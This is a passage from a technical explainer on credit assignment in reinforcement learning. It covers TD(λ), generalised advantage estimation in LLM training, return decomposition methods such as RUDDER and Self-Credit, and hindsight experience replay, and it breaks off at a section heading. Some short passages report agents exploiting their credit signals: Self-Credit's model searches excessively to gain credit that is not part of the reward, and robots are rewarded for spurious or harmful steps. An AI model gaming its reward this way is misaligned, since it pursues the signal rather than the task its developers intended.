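Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards for agents that collect their own data, when one fixed distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But an agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck where it gathers no useful data, so their algorithm estimates rewards and values together. Even a short horizon doesn't guarantee that a final reward is enough.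 In two-step problems they constructed, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the agent sees only the total reward, and about quadratically if it sees both rewards.

Language models violate the coverage assumption because each token extends the text, and the text so far is the state. Once two answers differ, they never return to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. If a new model makes each of 1,000 tokens in an answer just 10 per cent more likely than the old model did, the whole answer becomes more than 10⁴¹ times as likely. GRPO also doesn't estimate rewards for individual steps, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it directly even with good coverage. Developers can use methods that give steps separate credit, and *The Horizon Gap* (Chen,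 Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, describes a general move towards denser signals as tasks get longer.

Coverage is less of a problem when the old model succeeds fairly often. If it succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a text problem, a new model that reproduced only those successes would always succeed, and each of its answers would be 1/p times as likely as before. If p is 1 per cent, C is 100. But p can be very small on long tasks. If an agent gets each turn right 95 per cent of the time and a single mistake fails the task, it completes about 4 per cent of tasks with 64 turns and about 1 in 28,000 tasks with 200 turns.

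## Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

An agent can learn about its earlier actions before an episode ends if it estimates how well each state usually turns out. When a step takes it from a state with a low estimate to one with a high estimate, the change is useful feedback even before any reward arrives. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses these changes to improve the estimates.

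### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained TD learning with a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he gives rain a 50 per cent chance on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects Monday's forecast towards what happened. A TD method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 already did this, adjusting its evaluation of each position towards that of the next.

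For an agent with value estimates V(s), the temporal-difference error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

This is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. The one-step update corrects a fraction α of the error:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α δₜ.

The half-trained robot from earlier has a 0.4 chance of success when it reaches the key's square and a 0.6 chance once it has picked up the key. If its estimates are right and γ = 1, picking up the key produces a TD error of 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. This equals the advantage of picking up the key, and the robot gets this signal eight moves before any reward could arrive.

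### Seventeen successful episodes

The robot first needs accurate value estimates, and one-step learning builds them slowly. Suppose all its estimates start at 0 and it repeats the same 17-step solution in every episode. In the first episode, the first 16 steps earn no reward and lead only between states valued at 0, so their TD errors are zero. Only the last step has a nonzero error, so only the value of the state it starts from changes. In the second episode, the value of the state before that one changes too. The effect of the reward travels back one step per episode, so the first state's value doesn't change until the seventeenth episode.

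With α = 0.1, the first state's value is only about 10⁻¹⁷ after 17 successes and takes roughly 170 successes to reach half its final level. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" criticises TD learning for being this slow when rewards are long delayed, and introduces a later method that spreads the final reward over earlier steps.

Sutton pointed out that a learner could store the episode and update its states in reverse order, which carries the reward back to the start in a single pass. But the learner then has to wait for the episode to end, and with a small α the change still shrinks at every step back.

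### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace is a number attached to each state that records how recently and how often the agent visited it. At every step, the agent makes three updates:

e(s) ← γλ e(s) for every state,

e(sₜ) ← e(sₜ) + 1 for the current state,

V(s) ← V(s) + α δₜ e(s) for every state.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the traces fade. Because each TD error updates the values of all recently visited states, the robot's first success already changes the value of its first state. Sutton named this family of methods TD(λ). An agent can keep traces for its actions in the same way.

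Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, attribute the idea of eligibility traces to Klopf's 1972 hypothesis that a neuron stays eligible to learn for a short time after it fires. In Klopf's version, eligibility rises and then falls. In the 1980s, Barto, Sutton and others replaced this with a jump followed by a steady decay, which a computer can update with one multiplication per step.

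With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.891 per step. In the robot's first success, where only the last TD error differs from zero, the first of the 17 actions therefore gets 0.891¹⁶, or about 16 per cent, of the last action's credit. An action 1,000 steps back would get about 10⁻⁵⁰ of it. Other settings give very different results:

| γ | λ | Credit 16 steps back | 100 steps back | 1,000 steps back |
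|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 16% | 0.001% | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 85% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 44% | 0.6% | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This account, in which each error passes back to earlier states, is the backward view. The forward view starts from one state and looks ahead. An n-step return adds up n actual rewards and uses the value estimate for everything after them:

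Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ).

TD(λ) moves V(sₜ) towards a weighted average of these returns:

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ) [ Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λ Gₜ⁽²⁾ + λ² Gₜ⁽³⁾ + … ].

When the episode ends, the full return takes all the remaining weight. With λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, and with λ = 1 only the full return does. For the robot's first state and λ = 0.9, the full return has a weight of 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19. Discounting reduces the final reward to 0.85, and multiplying the two gives the same 16 per cent. The forward and backward views agree exactly if the agent keeps its value estimates fixed until the end of the episode.

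### Bias and variance

The full return is correct on average, but it includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. A one-step target includes much less randomness but inherits any error in the estimated value of the next state. Raising λ therefore reduces bias and usually increases variance.

Sutton illustrated the case for the one-step target with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. In one game she reaches an unfamiliar position, moves into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns from final results rates the unfamiliar position as a win, while a TD method usually rates it more accurately, as nearly as bad as the position that followed. But the TD method would be misled if the bad position always led to a win when entered from the unfamiliar one. It could also be misled in the robot's case if the state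 left out whether the robot was carrying the key, because each square would then have the same value with or without it.

Sutton also compared values of λ on random walks along a row of five positions, where the learner had to estimate the chance of leaving at the right-hand end. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through each set repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error. With a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3, partly because one-step learning (λ = 0) carries information back slowly. Learning from final outcomes (λ = 1) was worst in both cases. The problems were very small and the learner could store a separate value for every position, so the results are weak evidence about the best λ for a neural network.

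### Generalised advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used the same weighting to estimate advantages for policy gradient training:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The estimate is a single TD error when λ = 0 and the actual return minus V(sₜ) when λ = 1. A neural network called the critic computes V and is trained alongside the policy.

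Intermediate settings worked best in tests on simulated robots. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best values were λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ between 0.99 and 0.995. The robot learned a stable gait after the equivalent of about six days of real time. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 caused too much bias, which they considered worse than noise because more data can't remove it. Bias can also make training settle on a poor policy that small changes could still improve.

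They also showed that setting λ below 1 biases the estimate only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas setting γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic. Their objective was the undiscounted total reward, and an estimate with γ below 1 largely ignores effects more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away.

Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing the discount used in its advantage estimates as well as the one in its objective. Under an undiscounted objective, slower solutions to the key task are as good as 17-step ones. But if the training code uses γ = 0.99 in its advantage estimates, a wasted step by a robot that is sure to succeed gets a negative advantage, so training favours quicker solutions.

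### How language-model training sets λ

Many developers of language models use generalised advantage estimation within proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They commonly set γ to 1 so that training doesn't penalise long answers relative to short ones, as *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains. With γ fixed at 1, λ controls the trade-off between bias and variance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common default for λ, and *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used that value to train a reasoning model.

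In a 1,000-token answer, λ = 0.95 gives the final TD error a weight of less than 10⁻²² at the first token. The policy's updates at early tokens then depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's estimates, so any systematic error in the critic biases those updates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) proposes separate values of λ for the policy and the critic, so that the critic can learn from full returns while the policy keeps a lower λ to speed up training.

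Another approach ties λ to the length L of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(cL).

The final TD error then has a weight of about e^(−1/c) at the first token, regardless of length. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compared this rule with two fixed settings. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but results on held-out problems later fell markedly. Setting λ to 1 avoided the fall but slowed learning. The length-based rule with c = 0.4 (a weight of about 8 per cent) was the best compromise. The main experiments in *TPPO* (2026) use λ = 1. There is no agreed value, but these recent choices for long answers are much closer to 1 than the old default.

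Some developers avoid the question by using GRPO, which has no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few episodes. GRPO caught up as the number of episodes grew, because averaging over more episodes reduces the noise in GRPO's estimates but not the bias from PPO's critic.

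The critic helped more when episodes were longer. In a pendulum task with a reward only at the end, GRPO needed 4 episodes per update to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic when episodes lasted 5 steps. It needed 256 at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200 steps. For language-model agents with up to 64 turns, PPO was ahead at 512 episodes per update and level with GRPO at 2,048, though each setting had only one training run. The critics in these experiments received information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution to a mathematics problem, so ordinary critics might do less well.

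### Credit by recency

Traces assign credit by how recently an action happened, whether or not it caused the reward. Suppose the robot's first success takes 18 steps because it pushes against a wall once, immediately after picking up the key. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the pick-up gets 35 per cent of the last action's credit, while the useless push gets 40 per cent because it came later. In the example from Pignatelli and colleagues where the first of several choices alone decides the outcome, that choice would get the least credit.

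Further experience can correct this. The robot also pushes against walls in episodes that fail, so over many episodes the push turns out to be worth little. An accurate critic separates the two actions much sooner, because its estimate rises when the robot picks up the key but not when it hits a wall. *TPPO* shows that for language models with γ = λ = 1, the difference in credit between neighbouring tokens equals the change in the critic's estimate between them. If the critic gave every state the same value, every token would get the same credit, as in GRPO.

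Traces also credit only what happened in the episode. If the robot reaches the key by one of the 70 shortest routes, an ordinary trace strengthens that route and does not change the other 69. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) proposes also crediting states and actions that could have led to the same place but didn't this time.

A designer who knows that rewards arrive after a fixed delay might want to give the most credit to actions taken that long before the reward, which is closer to Klopf's original idea. Daley and colleagues found that this can make learning unstable. They tested a rule that updates each state's value estimate with the TD error from one step later. The test problem had two states and no rewards, so both correct values were 0. The two estimates moved further and further from 0 unless they started out equal. Daley and colleagues also proved that TD learning converges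 to the correct values if the weights on later errors never increase with distance, as in TD(λ).

### The same objective with different results

Changing λ does not change the agent's objective. When the agent stores a separate value for each state, its estimates of a fixed policy's values also converge to the same numbers for any λ. But λ affects the order in which the agent learns things, and this can determine which of several equally good solutions it finds first.

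Suppose the robot's first successful route goes over the vase and breaks it. With λ = 0, this success strengthens only the final move. The earlier moves stay close to random, so later successes by other routes can still shape them. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the first move gets 85 per cent as much credit as the last, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat the whole route and break the vase again. Designers who know λ can therefore partly predict which parts of the behaviour will settle first, although later training may undo an early habit.

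Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that λ also affects the length of a language model's answers. They assume a single reward at the end, γ = 1 and a critic whose estimates change little from token to token. For an answer of T tokens and λ below 1, the average PPO loss, which training tries to minimise, is then roughly proportional to

−R / ( T(1 − λ) ),

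where R is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. If R is negative, a longer answer has a smaller loss, and if R is positive, a shorter answer has a lower one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that training favours long answers when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds, although the reward doesn't mention length. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on four problems that it consistently failed to solve, with a reward of −0.5 every time, and found that the loss fell as the answers grew longer.

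That experiment is small, and λ isn't the only cause. The formula also depends on averaging the loss over the tokens in each answer, which is a separate choice in the training code. With λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on length, but Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the critic then grow with length and make training slow or unstable. Designers may need to know λ and the averaging rule, as well as the reward, to forecast how long a model's answers will be.

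## Spreading the final reward over earlier steps by return decomposition

Return decomposition divides credit by how much each step changed the forecast of the final result, rather than by how recently an action happened, as eligibility traces do. The agent is rewarded for each change at the step where it happens, so one late reward becomes a series of smaller rewards with the same total.

### Paying for changes in the forecast

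*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) treats credit assignment as a prediction problem. The RUDDER method trains a neural network on completed episodes to predict the return from the trajectory so far. It then rewards the agent at each step with the change in that prediction instead of the original reward.

Suppose that in a successful run of the key task, the network predicts a return of 0.1 at the start, 0.7 after the robot picks up the key and 1.0 when it reaches the door. If the prediction stays the same on all other steps, the new rewards are

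0.1 − 0 = 0.1 at the start,

0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for picking up the key,

1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 for reaching the door.

These rewards add up to 1, as before. If the robot picks up the key but runs out of time, the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0, and the rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and −0.7, which add up to 0. If the last prediction differs from the true return, RUDDER adds the difference as a correction at the end. For example, if the robot reached the door but the last prediction was only 0.9, the correction would be 0.1.

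With γ = 1 and no intermediate rewards, each change in the prediction has the same form as a TD error. But RUDDER's network learns directly from the returns of whole episodes, so it can connect the pick-up with the final result without first learning the value of every step in between, which one-step TD learning has to do.

The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and stores information as it goes. Its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new, so most steps get little or no reward. Successive predictions also rely on the same stored information, so their errors tend to cancel when RUDDER subtracts one from the other.

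RUDDER doesn't solve the exploration problem. If the robot has never succeeded, every return in the data is 0 and an accurate network predicts 0 at every step, which leaves no reward to redistribute. In their experiments on Atari games, Arjona-Medina and colleagues started training the network only after they had stored at least 32 stretches of play that didn't all have the same return. They also replayed episodes with large prediction errors more often, so that rare successes had more influence.

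### What return equivalence guarantees

Two reward schemes are return-equivalent if they give every policy the same expected return. With the final correction, RUDDER also keeps the return of each individual episode the same, which is a stricter condition. The new rewards therefore preserve the ranking of all policies, including which are best. The equivalence requires γ = 1, because discounting would make a reward worth more when it arrives earlier.

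The earlier bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key had no such guarantee, and it favoured a robot that never brought the key back. RUDDER gives an even larger reward for the pick-up, but that robot then loses 0.7 when time runs out, so its return is 0, as under the original reward.

Return equivalence alone doesn't make learning fast. Leaving the whole reward at the end is also return-equivalent, and so is dividing it equally among the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore add a condition for the best redistribution, which is that after any step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards must be zero. They prove that this holds for a given policy exactly when the expected reward at step t is

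q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where q is the action value under the original reward. The agent then gets the whole expected effect of an action at once, and can judge the action by averaging its immediate rewards.

For the half-trained robot from the first section, the move to the key's square had an action value of 0.4. Picking up the key has an action value of 0.6, so it receives an immediate reward of +0.2. Stepping away has an action value of 0.2, so it receives −0.2. These rewards equal the two actions' advantages.

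The condition depends on the policy, so the network's predictions have to change as the agent improves. A prediction of 0.7 after the pick-up is correct if the robot succeeds from there in 70 per cent of runs, because the expected remaining reward is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Once the robot succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, the expected remaining reward is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2, and the immediate reward understates the value of picking up the key. A learner that adds up all later rewards still optimises the original objective, but one that looks only at the immediate reward may make mistakes until the network's predictions are corrected.

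### The delayed-reward experiments

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks in which they could vary the delay. In one of these, Trace-Back, the agent spends 20 steps on a 15 by 15 grid, but only its first two moves matter. After those, it moves at random whatever action it chooses. Going up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other first two moves give 50 immediately and nothing later.

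The researchers counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90 per cent of the best expected return, averaged over 100 runs. RUDDER needed about 1,050. Q(λ), which uses eligibility traces, needed about 187,000 with λ = 0.9. Nine versions of potential-based shaping, in which designers add rewards according to a score for each state, needed between 36,000 and 210,000. When the delay increased from 20 to 25 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,240 episodes, while SARSA(λ), which also uses eligibility traces, went from 273,000 to 454,000.

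These differences are large, but the task suits RUDDER. With λ = 0.9, the second move gets only about 15 per cent of the credit for a reward 18 steps later. The comparison also leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which uses the full return and might have done well here, because the return depends only on the first two moves and the later ones add no noise. RUDDER was compared with Monte Carlo learning on two other artificial tasks, and was significantly faster at every delay tested.

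The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. RUDDER and the PPO baseline each trained on 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher average score during training in 32 games and the higher score at the end of training in 29, with PPO ahead in the rest. In Asterix, RUDDER averaged 18,054 during training and PPO averaged 10,554, while in Asteroids RUDDER averaged 4,905 and PPO averaged 22,065.

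Arjona-Medina and colleagues report considerable gains in four games they chose for their delayed rewards. In Seaquest, for example, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. They acknowledge that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the network takes extra time.

### Other ways to divide a return

Later methods differ mainly in how they find the reward for each step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several of them. The simplest is uniform redistribution, which gives every step an equal share of the return. In a 17-step success, each of the robot's actions would get 1/17 of the return. We can't tell from a single episode which actions mattered, but over many episodes, actions that appear mostly in successes get more reward on average.

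Another approach fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return, as in the least-squares method of Efroni and colleagues. This takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. Randomised return decomposition instead fits the rewards from a random subsequence of steps to the return, which takes less computation but is less accurate.

Lin and colleagues' method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two and trains a network to score the parts so that, for any cut, the two scores add up to the return. The cut can fall at any step, so each episode supplies many training examples. To find the reward for a step, Diaster takes the score of the trajectory up to and including that step and subtracts the score just before it. It then averages this difference over the histories that lead to the same state. The resulting reward depends only on the current state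 and action, whereas RUDDER's reward also depends on what came before.

Because of the averaging, Diaster's rewards match the original return on average for the policy in use, but not in every episode. The data also don't determine the exact split. In the key task, the robot could earn 0.6 for fetching the key and 0.4 for bringing it back, or 0.3 and 0.7, as long as it loses the first reward if it fails on the way back. Lin and colleagues show that these differences don't change the best policy, because they shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. They report that Diaster did better than earlier decomposition methods on simulated robots and mazes.

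### Credit for individual tool calls

A language-model agent's episode divides naturally into turns, each usually ending with a tool call. Several methods from 2026 use these turns to refine GRPO's uniform credit.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train agents that search through documents to answer a question. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. If ℓₖ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, the remaining gap is

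dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1,

and the credit for the next call is log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁). Suppose the gap starts at 2, stays at 2 after a search, then falls to 1 and to 0.5 as the agent opens two pages. The credits are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. Their total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by adding useless calls.

The search in this example gets no credit even though it found the pages. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, which raises the search's credit to 0.41. It also adds a share of the outcome advantage to the last few calls. It then combines the resulting turn credit with the usual GRPO advantage, weighting the turn credit by 0.2 and the outcome by 1.

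TRACE is not return-equivalent, since an episode can end with a wrong answer and still receive positive credit for finding the evidence. This changes the objective, but it also lets the agent learn when every attempt in a group fails, because TRACE still rewards the calls that made the correct answer more likely.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit using the agent's own choice of which turns mattered most. When its context gets long, the agent writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites these turns, usually two to five. Self-Credit then compares the citations across 16 attempts at the same question. In a successful attempt, it multiplies the advantage of a cited turn by 1.5. The multiplier rises to 2.5 if a similar turn is cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and drops to 1 if one is cited in any failed attempt. Turns cited repeatedly,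 but only in failed attempts, get a stronger penalty early in training. A useful search in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage, because the multipliers never change its sign.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* works out credit for a single step by comparing how well different attempts continued after reaching the same observation. It blends this local credit with credit for the whole episode, giving the local credit more weight when the agent's response was unusually surprising, meaning that the agent had assigned it a low probability. Local credit has a weight of 75 per cent for a response of average surprise and 100 per cent for one at least twice as surprising.

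All three methods came out ahead of GRPO in their developers' own comparisons:

| Source | Test | Model | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Average of four search benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| Tao and colleagues | Average of four search benchmarks | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus (document search) | Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 40.6% |
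| Yin and colleagues | BrowseComp-Plus (document search) | Qwen3-32B | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | ALFWorld (household tasks) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 96.9% |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | ALFWorld (household tasks) | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 98.2% |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | WebShop (online shopping) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8% | 81.0% |
| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | WebShop (online shopping) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 83.6% |

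Better credit explains only part of some of these gains. The GRPO agents in the Self-Credit experiments had no summaries for handling long contexts. A baseline with summaries but equal credit for all turns scored 32.1 per cent with the 8B model and 36.9 per cent with the 32B model. Self-Credit's gains over this baseline were 8.5 and 10.1 points. The test also had only 83 questions, although Yin and colleagues averaged the results over three seeds.

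The GRPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop come from another paper with a different training set-up. The adaptive mixture beat the GRPO figure on ALFWorld by about 24 points, but a closer comparison puts its benefit at about 11 points, because the 1.5B model reached 85.9 per cent using only whole-episode credit. A fixed half-and-half mixture reached 93.1 per cent. Each model was trained once, and the adaptive mixture's 96.9 per cent comes from the checkpoint that scored best in validation.

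Tao and colleagues trained their own GRPO baseline with the same data and tools, which makes their comparison cleaner. But their gains depended on the settings. With the 4B model on BrowseComp-Plus, giving too much weight to the credit for turns reduced accuracy from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent. Looking too many turns ahead reduced it to 28.9 per cent, slightly below GRPO's 30.0. These were single runs. TRACE also needs a short, known answer, so it is unclear whether it would work for an agent that writes software.

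### When a step predicts success without causing it

A network that predicts returns learns what correlates with success, even when it doesn't cause success. Suppose the training data for the key task mix episodes from older and newer versions of the robot. The newer versions succeed more often and happen to drive over a mat more often. Crossing the mat then predicts success without affecting it. If crossing the mat raises the network's prediction from 0.1 to 0.3, the robot gets 0.2 for crossing it and only 0.4 for picking up the key.

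Return equivalence limits the damage, because a learner that adds up later rewards gains nothing by crossing the mat. From the mat onwards, a successful robot collects 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9, and one that avoids the mat collects 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A learner that relies on immediate rewards would still learn to cross it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found spurious rewards in the Atari game Hero and list them among the reasons why RUDDER failed in some games.

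The network can also miss a real cause. A robot standing at the door with the key has obviously succeeded, so the network's prediction could rise only at that moment and not when the robot picks up the key. The rewards would still add up to 1, but most of the reward would arrive as late as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away and observed it in the game Double Dunk. To reduce it, they give the network the differences between successive frames and train it to predict the final return as early as possible.

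The newer methods rely on similar indirect evidence. TRACE might reward an agent for opening a page that mentions the correct answer without supporting it. In the ALFWorld experiments, the agent's choices varied more in states where it had given a more surprising response. That variation shows that the agent was undecided, but it doesn't show that the choice mattered. Self-Credit treats turns as contributing independently to the result. Yin and colleagues call this an approximation, because an agent can open a document only after a search has found it.

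Another weakness of Self-Credit is that the agent influences its own credit by choosing what to cite. When Yin and colleagues removed the penalty for turns cited repeatedly in failed attempts, the 8B model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Its accuracy fell from 40.6 to 26.5 per cent. They think the model was probably over-optimising for the extra credit, even though that credit was never part of the reward.

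### Dense rewards without a new preference

Return decomposition gives a reward at every step, but derives them all from the final result. In the key task, breaking the vase doesn't affect the return, so an accurate network's prediction doesn't change when the vase breaks, and the robot gets a reward of 0 for that step. All 4,900 quickest solutions still have a return of 1. If the robot happened to break the vase in its first successful attempts, an inaccurate network might even reward it for breaking the vase.

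TRACE adds a preference for finding evidence, but not for how the agent finds it. Even if the designers wanted the agent to avoid a certain website, the agent would get the same credit for a page from that site as for an equally informative page from another. To discourage those visits, the designers would have to include that preference in the reward.

Redistributed rewards can still help designers understand an agent, because they show which steps the network associates with success. In the game Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. A designer could inspect these rewards for signs of a bad habit, such as a regular reward for crossing the mat.

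The choice of method can also change behaviour that the outcome reward does not constrain. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiments, the 8B model averaged 13.4 turns per question when it wrote summaries and all turns received equal credit. It averaged 37.9 turns with Self-Credit and 62.6 with ECHO, which keeps selected turns in place of summaries and directs credit to those turns. ECHO took more than four times as many turns as equal credit but was no more accurate, at 32.1 per cent.

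## Hindsight relabelling and hindsight credit assignment

RUDDER has no reward to redistribute until the agent has succeeded at least once. Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by treating a failed episode as a successful attempt at a different goal. Hindsight credit assignment, despite the similar name, keeps the original goal and uses the result of an episode to estimate how much each action contributed to that result.

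### Learning from a missed shot

A hockey player who shoots the puck to the right of the net has failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this example to explain their relabelling method, HER. It trains a policy π(a | s, g), which chooses actions according to a goal g as well as the state. The reward is −1 at every step where the agent hasn't met the goal and 0 where it has. Training repeats four steps:

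1. Choose a goal, let the agent attempt it, and store every step of the episode with its reward.
2. Choose one or more substitute goals, usually states that the agent actually reached.
3. Recompute the reward for every step as if the substitute had been the goal all along, and store this second version too.
4. Train the agent on a random sample of stored steps, some with original goals and some with substitutes.

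The goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds, so a relabelled episode is still valid evidence about what its actions do. Because the agent chose those actions while pursuing the original goal, HER needs an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

In the key task, if the robot picks up the key but runs out of time in the centre of the room, HER stores the episode again with the goal "key in the centre", and the robot learns something about carrying keys. If the robot never touches the key, the substitute goal is "key in the far corner", where the key was from the start, so the robot learns nothing useful. Designers could avoid this by including the robot's own square in the goal. The robot would then learn to reach any square, including the key's, before it ever picked up the key.

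### Fifty bits and a robot arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested hindsight experience replay (HER) on a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With HER, the DQN solved it up to 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible patterns. Better exploration alone would not have been enough, because an agent could visit only a tiny share of those patterns.

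The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so it slides to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The researchers trained the arm with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an off-policy method for continuous movements, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

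DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding but not on the other two. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. For lifting, the researchers at first started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but they later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

The best substitute goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes for every stored step. The agent solved the sliding task almost perfectly only with this setup. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal, although training with several goals was faster.

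On a physical arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained with exact box positions and was not robust to small errors in the camera's estimates. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in the box positions, it succeeded in all five.

### When a denser reward did worse

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing the binary reward with a dense one based on the object's distance from the target. These rewards had the form

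λ |g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ,

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the action, and λ and p are settings that the researchers varied. The best version was simply the negative squared distance, −|g − x′|².

With these rewards, DDPG solved none of the three tasks, with or without HER; it succeeded only with the binary reward and HER. The researchers tried rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term that encouraged the gripper to approach the object, without success.

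Hindsight Experience Replay suggests two reasons why training with the distance reward failed. First, the reward measures something quite different from success, which depends only on whether the object ends up near the target. Second, it punishes the agent for moving the object the wrong way, which can discourage exploration. In some experiments the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A box starts 10 cm from its target, and an episode has 50 steps. One robot never touches the box. Another immediately pushes it onto the target in half of its episodes and knocks it 30 cm away from the target in the other half. Without discounting, their average returns are:

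| Reward | Never touches the box | Succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Negative squared distance (cm²) | −5,000 | −22,500 |
| Binary | −50 | −25 |

The robot that never succeeds scores higher under the distance reward. A robot that pushed the box accurately every time would score best under both rewards, but training may never produce one if early, clumsy pushes lower the return.

This result is good evidence against simple distance rewards, but it doesn't show that dense rewards are worse in general. The binary reward also failed without HER. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that a distance reward solves the bit-flipping task, and that other researchers had trained a robot to stack bricks using a reward with five carefully weighted terms. They accept that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but say that finding it takes a lot of knowledge of the task and may not be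 much easier than programming the behaviour directly. The experiment also replaced the binary reward with distance rewards, so it didn't test adding guidance to the original reward.

### Where relabelling misleads

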